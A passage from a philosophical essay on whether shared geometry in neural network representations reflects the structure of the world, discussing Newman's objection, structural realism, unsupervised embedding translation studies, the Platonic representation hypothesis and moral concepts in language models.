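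These results, however, depend on naming specific relations in the world, so they are not purely structural. For example, the claim that "the representations of these events lie in the order in which the events happened" uses the ordinary concept of time. Anyone who claims that a network shares the world's structure without naming the relations that have that structure needs another way to exclude invented relations like network-closeness.

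### Natural and lawful relations

One reply to Newman's objection is that only some relations count. David Lewis held that some properties and relations are natural, meaning roughly that they are fundamental and mark real similarities, while others are arbitrary groupings. Theodore Sider defends the related idea that the world has a privileged structure. If "these objects have the structure of a triangle" means that a natural relation among them has that structure, then D-distance does not qualify and the claim is no longer trivial. But to call a relation natural is to say something about it beyond its structure, and structural realists were supposed to make claims only about structure.

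Smithson sets two conditions for any reply that is consistent with structural realism. It must not add anything that the pessimistic induction threatens, and it must not rely on the content that the structural realist gave up. He thinks the appeal to naturalness risks violating both. Melia and Saatsi observed that people once counted being green and being hot as natural properties, and both turned out to cover several different underlying conditions. The same could turn out to be true of being an electron. Psillos added that someone who knows only a structure cannot tell whether the relations that have it are natural, because that requires knowing what the relations are. Lewis thought that natural properties come with fundamental causal powers, which physics investigates, but Jonathan Schaffer doubts that physics has reached the fundamental properties.

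The restriction to fundamental relations also looks too severe for neural networks. A language model might represent which cities are capitals or which animals look alike, and neither relation is fundamental. We could allow naturalness to come in degrees, but we would then need a reason to count "is the capital of" as more natural than "has a nearby representation in the network", and the geometry does not provide one.

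Melia and Saatsi prefer to add claims about laws to the Ramsey sentence, such as the claim that it is physically necessary for whatever has some hidden property to have an observable one too. The members of an arbitrary set may all happen to have an observable property, but no law of nature requires them to. Smithson objects that scientists revise their claims about laws as well. Newton's law of gravitation was supposed to hold for any two bodies, but it breaks down for extremely massive ones, and Fresnel's equations fail when the light is intense enough.

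This objection seems too strong. Worrall already accepts that equations usually survive only approximately and under limited conditions, and a claim about laws could survive in the same way. Smithson's other objection, that different cases call for different kinds of necessity, is harder to answer. A law of nature connects an electron's spin with the force on it in a magnetic field, but the connection between being water and being H₂O is stricter. To tell which kind of necessity to add, one would have to know what the theory is about, and not just the pattern of relations and observations.

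Ladyman and Don Ross say that the objection does not arise for ontic structural realism, because they do not think of a relation as a set of pairs. They take the structure of the world to include what must happen and what would happen under other conditions. Chakravartty also avoids the objection by relying on more than a bare pattern, since he believes in particular causal relations.

### The no-miracles argument as a reply

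Smithson thinks structural realists have had an answer all along. They believed that some relations have the structure in Fresnel's theory because of the no-miracles argument, which concerns relations that help to produce what we observe. On this view, the bright spot behind the disc would be a miracle unless relations with the right structure caused it. Sets of pairs assembled to fit the equations did not cause the spot, so the argument gives no reason to believe in them. Smithson therefore adds to each structural claim in the Ramsey sentence the claim that the no-miracles argument directly supports it.

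Smithson considers the objection that this changes nothing, because it would also be a miracle if a successful theory were wrong about how many unobservable things there are. The no-miracles argument would then support a claim about their number, from which the structure follows trivially. He answers that this reverses the order of the reasoning. We infer the number of unobservable things from evidence about their structure, just as we know that there are eight planets because we know how they are arranged.

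Even if exactly one relation fits the expanded description, it doesn't follow that the structural realist has identified it. The structural realist knows the relation only as whichever one fits the description, just as a detective can know that exactly one person committed a burglary without knowing who it was.

Anyone who rejects the no-miracles argument can reject this reply too, as Smithson acknowledges. The reply also excludes invented relations only because they do not cause the bright spot, which is a claim about what relations do. Smithson accepts that this claim goes beyond structure and thinks critics take the slogan "only structure" too literally. This seems right as a defence of Worrall, who relied on the no-miracles argument from the start. But it means that a structural realist has to believe at least one thing about unobservable relations besides their structure.

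*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies the no-miracles argument to neural networks. Networks often make accurate predictions about data they were not trained on. According to the argument, this would be miraculous if their representations and computations did not at least roughly correspond to entities and laws in the training data, "and thus in the natural world". The step from the data to the world is the argument's weak point. A model trained on text might predict text well because it has learned which words occur together. Its success is good evidence that its representations correspond to something that matters for prediction, but that could be any of several things.

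### Correspondences that a system uses

Philosophers of mind face the same difficulty with brains. If a brain state represented everything that shares its structure, it would represent almost everything. Many therefore hold that a structural correspondence counts as representation only if the system uses it and succeeds because of it. Williams applies this idea to language models, largely following Nicholas Shea's account.

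The standard example is the place cells in a rat's brain. Each place cell is most active when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots excite one another strongly, so the connections between cells correspond to the layout of the rat's surroundings. According to several models of navigation, the rat uses these connections to plan a short route before setting off. If the connections matched the layout less well, the rat would choose worse routes.

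Shea's account requires the system's processing to be sensitive to the internal relation. The shades of different neurons might happen to correspond to something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. The account also requires the correspondence to help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. The pattern of activity in a frog's brain could by chance match the arrangement of asteroids in a distant galaxy, but that match would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

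Invented relations fail the second requirement. The thousand cities match the model's geometry perfectly when the relation is network-closeness, but they would match a useless model's geometry just as well, because we define the relation separately for each model. A match that is perfect for every model cannot explain why one model answers questions about cities better than another. A match with geographical distance can explain this, because it is closer for some models than for others.

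There is some evidence that language models meet the first requirement. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that when a model names the capital of Poland, one of its layers adds a vector that changes the expected output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, the model tended to produce "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The intervention often failed to change the answer, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect at all. Still, the result suggests that the model uses the step from a country's vector to its capital's vector.

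The second requirement is harder to test because these models deal only in text. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone wrote about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about which word people are most likely to write next. Whether it has succeeded depends on its task, which Williams thinks its training determines. Training on ordinary text rewards likely words, and later training on human ratings can also reward true answers, because raters prefer them.

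A model whose only task is to predict words might still do so by first inferring the facts. To test this, Williams proposes altering a model's representations to fit either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the statistics of text more closely, and seeing which change improves the model's performance more. The real pairs and the text statistics can differ, since people probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra.

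Yida Chen and colleagues ran part of such an experiment in 2023. They pushed two language models' representations of cities away from the positions that a probe associated with the cities' true locations, and the models became much worse at naming the country each city is in. But they did not try the corresponding change for the statistics of text, so the models may rely on a pattern in the text that resembles a map. Williams also notes that the researchers scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models were trained only to predict text.

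This reply suits neural networks better than light waves, because researchers can alter a network's representation and observe the effect. Like the other replies, though, it adds something beyond structure. A representation's connection to the world comes from what the system does with it and why the system succeeds, and two networks with the same geometry could differ in both.

### Why comparing two networks is different

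A comparison between two networks does not run into Newman's objection in the same way. Researchers who compute a similarity score choose the relation in advance, as distance or nearness in each network's own space, rather than looking for any relation that makes the representations match. The shared inputs determine which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other. The first picture's representation in one network is paired with its representation in the other, even if a different pairing would fit better.

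With both of these fixed, the two geometries can fail to match. If the three pairs among three inputs have distances of 3, 4 and 5 in one network and 5, 3 and 4 in the other, every pair's distance differs between the networks, even though the inputs form the same triangle in both.

The shuffling test for chance agreement shows how much the agreement depends on how captions are paired with pictures. When Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, they changed only this pairing and left the language model's geometry the same. That change alone reduces the expected overlap between neighbours to chance. The information about which caption belongs to which picture comes from outside both geometries.

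Newman's objection returns if a measure does not specify the relation in advance. Canonical correlation in effect picks the relation after seeing the data, so its perfect scores can be uninformative.

A high score under a stricter measure is therefore a real discovery about the two networks, but it doesn't show that either network matches anything else. Newman's objection still applies to the claim that the shared geometry is also the structure of the world, unless someone specifies which relation in the world the geometry corresponds to or explains how the networks use that correspondence.

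### When a structure fits itself in several ways

The problem so far, which we can call the existence problem, is that some relation always fits. There is also a uniqueness problem, which is that a structure may fit the same things in more than one way even when we know exactly which relation is meant.

In a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5, no two corners have the same pair of distances to the others, so we can tell from the distances alone which corner is which. In a triangle with three equal sides, all six ways of assigning the labels A, B and C fit the distances. Some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. If the seven points were evenly spaced and had no labels, we could rotate the circle by any number of days or reverse its direction, so fourteen assignments of days to points would fit equally well and we couldn't tell from the geometry which point was Monday.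 In ethics, the permutation problem raises the same difficulty for moral terms that we define by their relations to one another.

Real representations are rarely so regular, but near symmetry can also lead to the wrong match. Suppose one network has distances of 6 from A to B, 5 from A to C and 5.1 from B to C. In a second network the last two are swapped, so A to C is 5.1 and B to C is 5. If we match the networks without labels, the best fit pairs A with B and B with A. Every distance then agrees exactly, but the pairing is wrong. We can find the right pairing from geometry only if the irregularities the networks share are larger than the differences between them.

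Larger structures have many more possible pairings, but each pairing also has to match more distances. Twenty points allow about 2.4 billion billion pairings, and a wrong pairing that moves many of the points has to reproduce most of the 190 distances between them by accident. Researchers can hide the right pairing and try to recover it, which tests whether real geometries are irregular enough to determine it.

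### Matching without paired data

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, ran such a test on text embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single vector. They gave their method, vec2vec, one million vectors from each of two models. The two sets came from different passages, so vec2vec had no examples of the same text in both spaces. It learned to translate vectors from one space to the other. The translated vectors had to be hard to tell from genuine ones, translating a vector there and back had to return roughly the original, and the dot products among the vectors had to stay about the same.

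To test the result, the researchers translated the vectors of 8,192 new passages and checked how often the nearest vector in the other space belonged to the same passage. A random guess would be right about once in 8,192 tries. Across twenty combinations of source and target, vec2vec's accuracy was between 82 and 100 per cent. Six of these are weak evidence, because the models were built on the same earlier network and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation, but the other fourteen had the same range. When the researchers removed the constraint on dot products for one pair of unrelated models, accuracy fell from 91 per cent to zero.

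These figures come from the best of several training runs. In a reliability check, 14 of 15 runs reached 80 per cent accuracy for a pair of related models, but only 3 of 15 did so for an unrelated pair. If someone has to know some true matches to recognise a good run, geometry alone is not enough to solve the problem. The translators also did worse on unfamiliar material. On medical records, accuracy for unrelated models ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, and for translations to and from CLIP, which was trained partly on pictures, it ranged from 0 to 72 per cent.

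A failed run could mean that the geometry fits in several ways, or only that the search went wrong. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, provides evidence that the search was to blame. His method relies almost entirely on rotation and works as follows:

1. Sort each model's vectors into 20 clusters, and list how similar the centres of the clusters are to one another.
2. Find the pairing of clusters that makes the two lists agree best.
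3. Describe every vector by its similarity to the matched centres, and use these descriptions to find rough counterparts in the other space.
4. Find the rotation or reflection that best carries the vectors onto their counterparts, then look for closer counterparts and repeat.

If *S*ᴬ(*i*, *j*) is the similarity of clusters *i* and *j* in the first space, and *S*ᴮ is the same for the second, the second step looks for the pairing *π* with the largest value of

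sum over all *i* and *j* of *S*ᴬ(*i*, *j*) × *S*ᴮ(*π*(*i*), *π*(*j*))

This step is a small instance of the uniqueness problem. Dar conjectured that the similarities among clusters are enough to determine the pairing. A single attempt was often unreliable, so he repeated the clustering and matching 30 times and combined the results.

On the same five embedding models, Dar's method was right 96 to 100 per cent of the time and gave nearly the same result in each of three runs. It used 60,000 sentences in total and took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec needed days on specialised hardware. The method was unreliable on one pair of models until he used 30 clusters, and even then its accuracy occasionally fell to about 90 per cent. So for these models the geometry appears to determine the pairing, and most of vec2vec's failed runs probably failed because the search did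 not find it.

Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used Dar's method on brain scans. Eight people had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs in a scanner, most of them up to three times. For each person, the researchers trained an encoder, a program that turned the scanner's measurements into a shorter vector and learned to give similar vectors to repeated viewings of the same photograph. They then looked for rotations that would map one person's vectors onto another's, using only photographs that the others had not seen. To choose among ten candidate rotations for each pair of people without any known matches, they checked that going from one person to a second and on to a third gave about the same result as going directly.

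They tested the rotations on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen but that were not used in training. The nearest vector in the other person's space belonged to the right photograph 78 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent by chance. When they combined the rotations so that all eight people shared one space, this rose to 82 per cent. Rotations fitted with known matches reached 88 per cent, so geometry alone achieved most of the accuracy possible with known matches.

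The encoders may account for part of this result. All eight had the same design and training objective, which could have made the vectors more alike than the brain activity was. A different matching method found the right photograph about 1 per cent of the time with simplified scanner measurements and 46 per cent of the time with the encoders' vectors. The encoders may only have removed noise, but the researchers acknowledge that they have not yet separated the encoders' contribution from that of the brains.

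A match can also be correct when the two geometries differ, because the right vector only has to be nearer than the others. The correlation between two people's tables of dissimilarities averaged 0.63. In Dar's experiments, after he had subtracted the average vector of each space, the cosine similarity between a translated vector and its true counterpart averaged between 0.49 and 0.71 (1 means that they point in the same direction). The success of rotations suggests that distances match fairly well among text embedding models and among people, but Marcos-Manchón and colleagues note that establishing this would require testing the distances directly.

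These experiments largely answer the uniqueness problem for systems that are already quite similar. They do not address the existence problem, because both methods compare representations only with other representations, not with the world. Jha and colleagues did learn about the world in one sense, since they used their translations to recover information about the contents of up to 80 per cent of a set of corporate emails, including names and dates, from the vectors alone. But they could do this only because they had translated the vectors into the space of a model they could run themselves, where they knew which vectors went with which texts. With two unknown models, they could have worked out which vectors corresponded without learning what any of the emails said.

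## Whether shared geometry reflects the world, the data or human practice

The geometry of two networks' representations can match closely without matching anything else. A realist therefore needs a further argument to infer the world's structure from shared geometry. The obvious one adapts the no-miracles argument to networks, claiming that independent learners would be unlikely to keep arriving at the same successful structure unless the world had that structure. Critics reply that the learners are not independent, because people designed the networks and produced the photographs and sentences used to train them.

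### The structural no-miracles argument

In premises, the argument runs:

1. Separately trained networks share structure, even when one learned from pictures and another from text.
2. These networks succeed at a wide range of tasks, including on inputs they never met in training.
3. The best explanation of the agreement and the success together is that the shared structure is, at least approximately, the structure of the world.
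4. So the shared structure is probably the world's.

Unlike the ordinary no-miracles argument, this one claims truth only for the structure and leaves open what has it.

Any part of a single network's internal structure might explain its success, and a quite different structure might have worked as well. If many successful networks develop the same structure, it is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. But agreement can have other causes, such as shared data or design, so most of the dispute is about premise 3.

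*Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) challenges premise 2 with a dilemma. Realists give most weight to novel predictions, and the paper denies that machine-learning models make predictions in the required sense. A defender could instead count a model as successful if it handles inputs that differ in kind from its training data. The paper replies that such outputs are closer to accommodation, or fitting a theory to results already known, and that success of this kind can be explained without a miracle. This objection is serious if the argument rests on the outputs of individual models. It matters less for the agreement between vision and language models, because nobody trained either kind to match the other.

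Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, saw a more general threat to realism. Networks make "naked predictions", numbers that come with no account of what exists, and if science can succeed with these, antirealism may win. This threatens structural realists less than other realists, because they never expected a theory to reveal the nature of things. But they still have to find a relation in the world that the network's structure matches.

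### Similarity as co-occurrence

One candidate for the endpoint of convergence, proposed by Huh and colleagues, is how often things occur together. They proved that, in an idealised world, networks trained on different kinds of data would all represent this relation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* notes that researchers have not agreed on an endpoint.

The idealised world is a sequence of separate events, each of which can produce a picture, a caption or some other observation. A network learns to distinguish positive pairs of observations, which occurred close together in time, from negative pairs, which were drawn independently. Its score for a pair is the dot product of the two observations' representations. This is a form of contrastive learning.

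Bayes' rule gives the odds that a pair of observations *a* and *b* is positive:

P(positive | *a*, *b*) ÷ P(negative | *a*, *b*) = [P(*a*, *b*) ÷ (P(*a*) × P(*b*))] × (share of positive pairs ÷ share of negative pairs)

P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a positive pair consists of *a* and then *b*. P(*a*) × P(*b*) is the probability that an independently drawn pair does. The last factor is the same for every pair, so it becomes a constant when we take logarithms. If the network learns to match the logarithm of the odds, then

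*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) ÷ (P(*a*) × P(*b*))] + constant

where *f*(*a*) is the representation of *a*. The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information of *a* and *b*.

Suppose a picture of a beach has probability 0.4 and a picture of a gull has probability 0.25. If they were unrelated, they would occur together with probability 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.1. If they actually occur together with probability 0.2, that is twice as often as chance, so the dot product of their representations is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, plus the constant. The logarithm would be 0 for unrelated observations and negative for observations that occur together less often than chance.

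Suppose another network learns from captions. If every event has one caption and no two events share one, the captions for the beach and the gull occur together exactly as often as the pictures do. Their dot product in the second network must therefore also be 0.69 plus a constant. The same holds for every pair. Centring both sets of representations removes the constants and leaves the same dot products in each, so the two sets differ only by a rotation or reflection.

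The proof needs unlimited data and training that finds the best solution. It also needs a world smooth enough for some set of vectors to have the required dot products, and the beach and the gull show how this can fail. The squared distance between two representations is

*f*(*a*) · *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) · *f*(*b*) − 2 *f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*)

which cannot be negative. It follows that P(*a*, *a*) × P(*b*, *b*) must be at least P(*a*, *b*)². But beaches pair with gulls in 0.2 of all cases, which leaves at most 0.2 for beaches with beaches and 0.05 for gulls with gulls. The product is at most 0.01, and 0.2² is 0.04. No vectors fit these figures exactly, so a real network would have to approximate them. The difficulty disappears if things persist for long enough that a beach is often followed by another view of a beach.

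The most demanding assumption is that no kind of data loses information about the events behind it. The example can be extended to include pigeons, which have a probability of 0.3 and form a pair with beaches with probability 0.03. That is a quarter of what chance would produce, so the logarithm is −1.39. If the captions describe both gulls and pigeons as "a bird", the text network finds "beach" with "bird" in 0.23 of the pairs, where chance would produce 0.22 (0.4 × 0.55), so the logarithm is 0.04. The vision network learns that gulls go with beaches and pigeons do not. The text network learns almost nothing about how beaches and birds are related, and more captions of the same kind would not help.

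Huh and colleagues acknowledge that images and text may not carry all the same information. Words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to convey in a photograph. They suggest that the amount of information two networks' data have in common limits how closely the networks' representations can agree, which fits the finding that better captions raise agreement.

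They also tried the idea on real data, building representations of colours from how often the colours occurred together in small photographs. These representations roughly matched the way colours look to people, as Abdou and colleagues had found for language models.

### Deciding which observations belong together

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved a similar theorem for a method that researchers use in practice. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns to give similar representations to two inputs that its designers have declared to be views of the same thing. A further requirement stops it from giving every input the same representation. Suppose the pairs for pictures and the pairs for text link the same states of the world, and the best solution is unique up to rotation. Then a network trained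 on the pictures and one trained on the text will learn the same representation up to rotation, because both are solving the same problem in different coordinates.

One version of the theorem allows a scene to have many captions but still requires each caption to determine its scene, and real captions don't. An ordinary language model, which learns to predict the next word, gets at best the weaker guarantee that holds for classifiers, agreement up to an invertible linear map.

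The choice of pairs affected how closely the text networks' geometry matched that of a vision network. Balestriero and LeCun trained text networks on five captions for each of 29,000 photographs. The neighbour overlap with a separately trained vision network was 0.062 when the pairs were different captions of one photograph, 0.047 when they were two damaged copies of a single caption, and 0.042 for a network that predicted the next word. Chance was 0.01. Two copies of one caption share its wording as well as its subject, so the network uses some of its dimensions to represent wording, which has no counterpart in a vision network.

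They then trained a text network with 109 million weights on texts from 940 million web images. On the Wikipedia pictures and captions that Huh and colleagues had used, its overlap with a vision model was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for a language model about 660 times its size. This comparison is imperfect because an image-captioning program wrote two of the three texts for each picture, so the training text already contained the output of a vision system. But different pairings also produced different results on identical texts. With 2.16 million images, the overlap was 0.108 for pairs of texts about one image and 0.071 for next-word prediction.

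Vision models showed the same dependence. DINOv2, which was trained on pairs of crops from the same image, agreed more with a new network trained on crops of single video frames (0.144) than with one trained on different frames of the same clip (0.132).

Balestriero and LeCun conclude that a network trained on two observations of one scene learns a representation that "belongs to the world", which is more than the theorem proves. Two captions of a photograph share whatever both writers thought worth mentioning, and this may reflect the scene or the habits of people who write captions. The theorem guarantees agreement once someone has decided which observations belong together, but it doesn't show that the decision was correct.

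### Platonic and structural realist readings

The same uncertainty affects the value of 0.69. Gulls and beaches might occur together in pictures because gulls gather on beaches, or because people photograph gulls on beaches and ignore them in car parks. The formula gives the same result in both cases.

On the Platonic reading, the network recovers the events behind the pictures and captions. Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is getting closer to the truth. Laudan used his list of failed theories to argue against that view. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) separate several claims that the Platonic reading combines. Networks might share a structure without sharing more of it over time, the shared structure might be accurate or inaccurate, and an accurate structure might still describe nothing fundamental.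 They accept that networks share a structure but reject the claim that it represents the fundamental structure of reality.

One of their objections is that representations can be similar even when the thing represented doesn't exist. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have similar neighbours, such as words for serpents and monsters, and so do pictures of dragons, but there are no dragons to explain the similarity. Another objection concerns qualities that depend on the perceiver. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in the same water, it feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Many philosophers think that words for such qualities describe our responses rather than the objects, and some think the same of moral terms such as "good". Huh and colleagues' experiment with colours is open to this objection because it recovered the structure of colours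 as people see them.

Ramidi and Scharp also use Nelson Goodman's word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" could define "green" in the same contrived way. Our ordinary categories might also look contrived in whatever vocabulary describes the world most fundamentally. Huh and colleagues are optimistic partly on the grounds that networks prefer simple solutions and the laws of nature are simple. Goodman's example weakens this argument, since what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary.

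These objections count against the claim that the shared structure is fundamental, but the proof does not depend on that claim. Huh and colleagues allow an event to be a label for observations "with no further physical meaning". They add in a footnote that the Platonic reality could then be the pattern of probabilities itself.

This interpretation is close to structural realism. A structural realist could say that events really do occur together in the pattern the networks share, whatever the events are in themselves. Newman's objection does not apply to this claim, because the relation is specified in advance. The claim is also weaker than the Platonic reading, because events can occur together without being fundamental.

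The hidden events play no independent role in the proof. It assumes that they correspond one to one with observations, so their statistics are the same as those of the observations. Worrall needed relations among unobservable things, such as the reversal of reflected light, but co-occurrence among pictures is a relation among observable things. An antirealist can therefore accept everything the proof establishes.

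Structural realism may also be uncommon among machine-learning researchers. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, classified five papers by whether they treated structure as something networks discover or something people and training impose. Three fell under structural idealism, the view that structures are human constructs that help us organise experience and make predictions. The other two each fell under a different kind of structuralism, and none fell under structural realism.

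This is weak evidence about the field. Culcu started with 27 papers and kept five, partly because they were easy to follow without specialist knowledge, and no second reader checked the classifications. None of the five was about convergence between networks, and one was Hooker and Hooker's essay on realism. Huh and colleagues openly compare their work to a form of realism, but their paper was not in the sample.

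### Phenomena, use and content

Van Fraassen's empiricist structuralism, set out in *Representation* (2006), fits the proof more easily. He agrees that all we know is structure, but he means that science represents observable phenomena as fitting inside abstract structures. The knowledge that accumulates when theories change is empirical. On this view, the structure networks share is the structure of the phenomena in their training data, and its success requires nothing more.

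Van Fraassen adds that a structure never represents anything by itself. In the double-slit experiment, light passes through two narrow openings and lands on a screen. Physicists divide the screen into small areas, count the hits in each and smooth the counts into probabilities. They compare their theory with these probabilities, which he calls a data model. The data model is the right description of the experiment because people attend to some features of the screen and ignore others, not because of anything in the mathematics.

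A table of co-occurrences is a data model too. Someone decided what counts as one observation and how close in time two observations must be to count as a pair. A realist might answer that some divisions are natural and that good choices follow them. Van Fraassen replies that "natural" has no meaning here beyond its role in that answer.

Gentile (2017), in *The Scope of the Construction of Experience in Empiricist Structuralism*, examines the objection that van Fraassen's empiricist structuralism leaves out reality because it tests theories only against mathematical models of data. Van Fraassen distinguishes a theory's adequacy to the phenomena from its adequacy to someone's description of them, but says that anyone checking a theory can only compare one representation with another. Gentile finds his solution unsatisfactory and proposes a different one. The objection also has some force for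 networks, but people do not decide everything that enters the data. A camera pointed at a beach records whatever gulls are there, including ones the photographer never noticed.

*Reality and Practice*, a 2026 paper, interprets the convergence using Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. It accepts the measurements and the mathematics, but points out that both concern only relations among representations, so neither requires the Platonic reality. Wittgenstein held that the members of a category such as "game" need not share any one feature and may instead resemble each other in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. According to the paper, networks learn such categories because the categories are useful, and pictures go with words because people use them together in a physical world that limits what people can do. On this view, networks converge on a system of use, and the measured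 geometry reflects practices at one point in time, which continue to change.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, ask what would make the shared states represent anything. They start from a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when a dog is present, but a horse in poor light also triggers it. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse causes an error. But if a state represents whatever triggers it, this one represents "dogs or badly lit horses", and there is no error. Two networks that both mistook badly lit horses for dogs could agree perfectly, and we could not tell from their agreement whether their shared state represented "dogs" or "dogs or badly lit horses".

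Many philosophers answer that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that evolution supplies the function. On this view, neither networks nor Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person, created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp, would represent anything. On Shea's more generous account, Swampman's states have no settled content at first but can acquire it as he learns from success and failure. Landau and Keren think that training could give networks' states content in the same way. To establish what a network represents, researchers would have to study both how it arranges its internal states and how it uses them, as Shea's account requires.

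Landau and Keren cite Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance as a sign that the problem has practical consequences. But the problem would remain even if every similarity score were perfect, because a score compares only patterns.

### Shared data as a common cause

Ramidi and Scharp think networks agree because their data record the world as people experience it. Things we experience together, such as mountains and trails, also appear together in our writing and photographs. Our equipment also records roughly what we perceive. Ordinary cameras capture only light with wavelengths of about 380 to 780 nanometres, roughly the range human eyes detect, and people usually hold them at eye level. Sound recordings cover the range of human hearing.

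This explanation gives the world a role, since the world causes the experience, but it undermines the networks' independence as sources of evidence. If two newspapers print the same account because both bought it from one news agency, the second adds no further evidence. Likewise, if everything in the pictures and the text came through human experience, we would learn little about the world from agreement between networks that we had not already learned from agreement among people.

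*Representing Beauty* (2025) answers that networks also come to resemble human brains, which did not learn from the same datasets. The resemblance is evidence against attributing the convergence to a particular collection of pictures, but not against Ramidi and Scharp's suspicion that human brains are the common source of all the collections. The paper itself attributes the brain's representations to both shared biology and the physical world.

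Evidence from outside human experience would be more informative, and Ramidi and Scharp describe two examples. In one, Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues compared recordings of human and macaque brain responses to the same 92 pictures of objects, and found that the two species' brains arranged the pictures in partly similar ways. Monkeys do not read or take photographs, but they share much of our visual system, and people chose the pictures.

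The other example concerns smell. Ritesh Kumar and colleagues found that people tend to describe chemically similar molecules in similar terms, such as "citrus" or "woody". A program could predict the descriptions from chemical features alone with scores of about 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The match is only moderate, but it is the kind of evidence a realist needs, because it connects a structure in human descriptions to one that chemists can establish without relying on what people perceive.

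Shared design could also explain why networks develop similar representations. Many training methods push representations towards a standard shape, for instance by spreading them evenly over a sphere, which could make unrelated networks easier to match. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports a test with networks that learn to predict how a scene will change. The networks began with different vision models, and learning the same task made their representations more alike. But the three that used vision transformers became similar to one another, while one that used a ResNet, an older design, stayed apart, which suggests that differences in design limited the convergence.

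### Evidence that would separate the readings

Ramidi and Scharp propose training networks on a simulated world whose structure researchers already know. A program would generate pictures, sounds and descriptions from the same hidden events, and researchers could compare the networks' shared geometry with that known structure. To separate the influence of the world from that of the data, they could also bias the data, for example by keeping most of the pictures of gulls on beaches and few of gulls elsewhere. For Huh and colleagues' idealised learner, the formula implies that the geometry would follow the biased data. Real networks might correct the bias using other parts of their data, such as a written description of where gulls live. The more they corrected it, the stronger the case that they had learned about the world behind the data.

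Comparisons across cultures would test another rival explanation, that the agreement reflects the customs of one society. If networks trained on texts from societies with little contact still agreed, those customs could not explain it, though human biology still could. Agreement with recordings from other species would weaken the biological explanation, especially if the animals encountered scenes that people had not selected. Agreement with data from instruments that detect what human senses miss would weaken it further. A realist should expect some agreement to remain after each of these changes. If it disappeared once the data no longer came from humans, the shared-data explanation would look right.

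The reading in *Reality and Practice* implies that the geometry should change as practices change. Researchers could test this by training similar networks on texts from different decades and comparing the relations between words. If the arrangement of words for family roles shifted and that of words for metals did not, practice would explain the arrangement of the family words better. But *Reality and Practice* also says the physical world constrains practice, so its defenders could accept stability as readily as change. For the test to count against the reading, they would have to say in advance which relations they expect to change.

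None of these experiments would decide between van Fraassen and the structural realist, because both could accept every result. They could accept even a perfect match between a network's geometry and a simulated world, since the researchers who built the simulation can observe its hidden events and compare them with the network. Outside a simulation nobody can make that comparison, and the two sides disagree about whether a network's success is a reason to believe in structure beyond what anyone observes.

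## The geometry of moral concepts in language models and what it leaves out

Most research on convergence has used photographs, captions and general text. A structural claim about ethics needs evidence about moral concepts, and two studies from 2026 measured how language models arrange them. Both used Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns, called foundations. The theory predicts that these fall into two groups. Care, fairness and liberty (a later addition) protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people together.

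### Foundations as directions

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the first five foundations in 14 models from four families (Llama, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral), with 7 to 70 billion weights each. The models form seven pairs, each consisting of a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a version of the same model that its developers trained further to follow instructions.

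For each foundation, the researchers collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. They collected as many about breaches of mere social convention. A language model wrote most of the scenarios, and human experts checked them. At each layer, the foundation's vector is a difference of averages:

*v* = average representation of the foundation's scenarios − average representation of the convention scenarios

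They then measured how far the representations of Reddit posts, which people had labelled by moral foundation, extend along the vector. If the vector for care represents care, posts about care should score higher on it than non-moral posts.

In all seven base models, all five vectors passed this test. The gap between the two sets of posts ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations and was usually largest for authority and smallest for loyalty. Since base models are trained only to predict text, Yu and colleagues conclude that ordinary language is enough to produce distinct moral directions.

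These gaps are modest. In the typical base model, a random post about authority scored above a random non-moral post about 61 per cent of the time, and a post about loyalty did so 56 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. The researchers also used the layer with the largest gap for each concept, which inflates the figures somewhat. They describe the models as encoding moral concepts "in a way that is isomorphic to human judgment". An isomorphism would require every relation among the concepts to match, but this test shows only that each vector tends to give higher scores to posts that people put in the same category.

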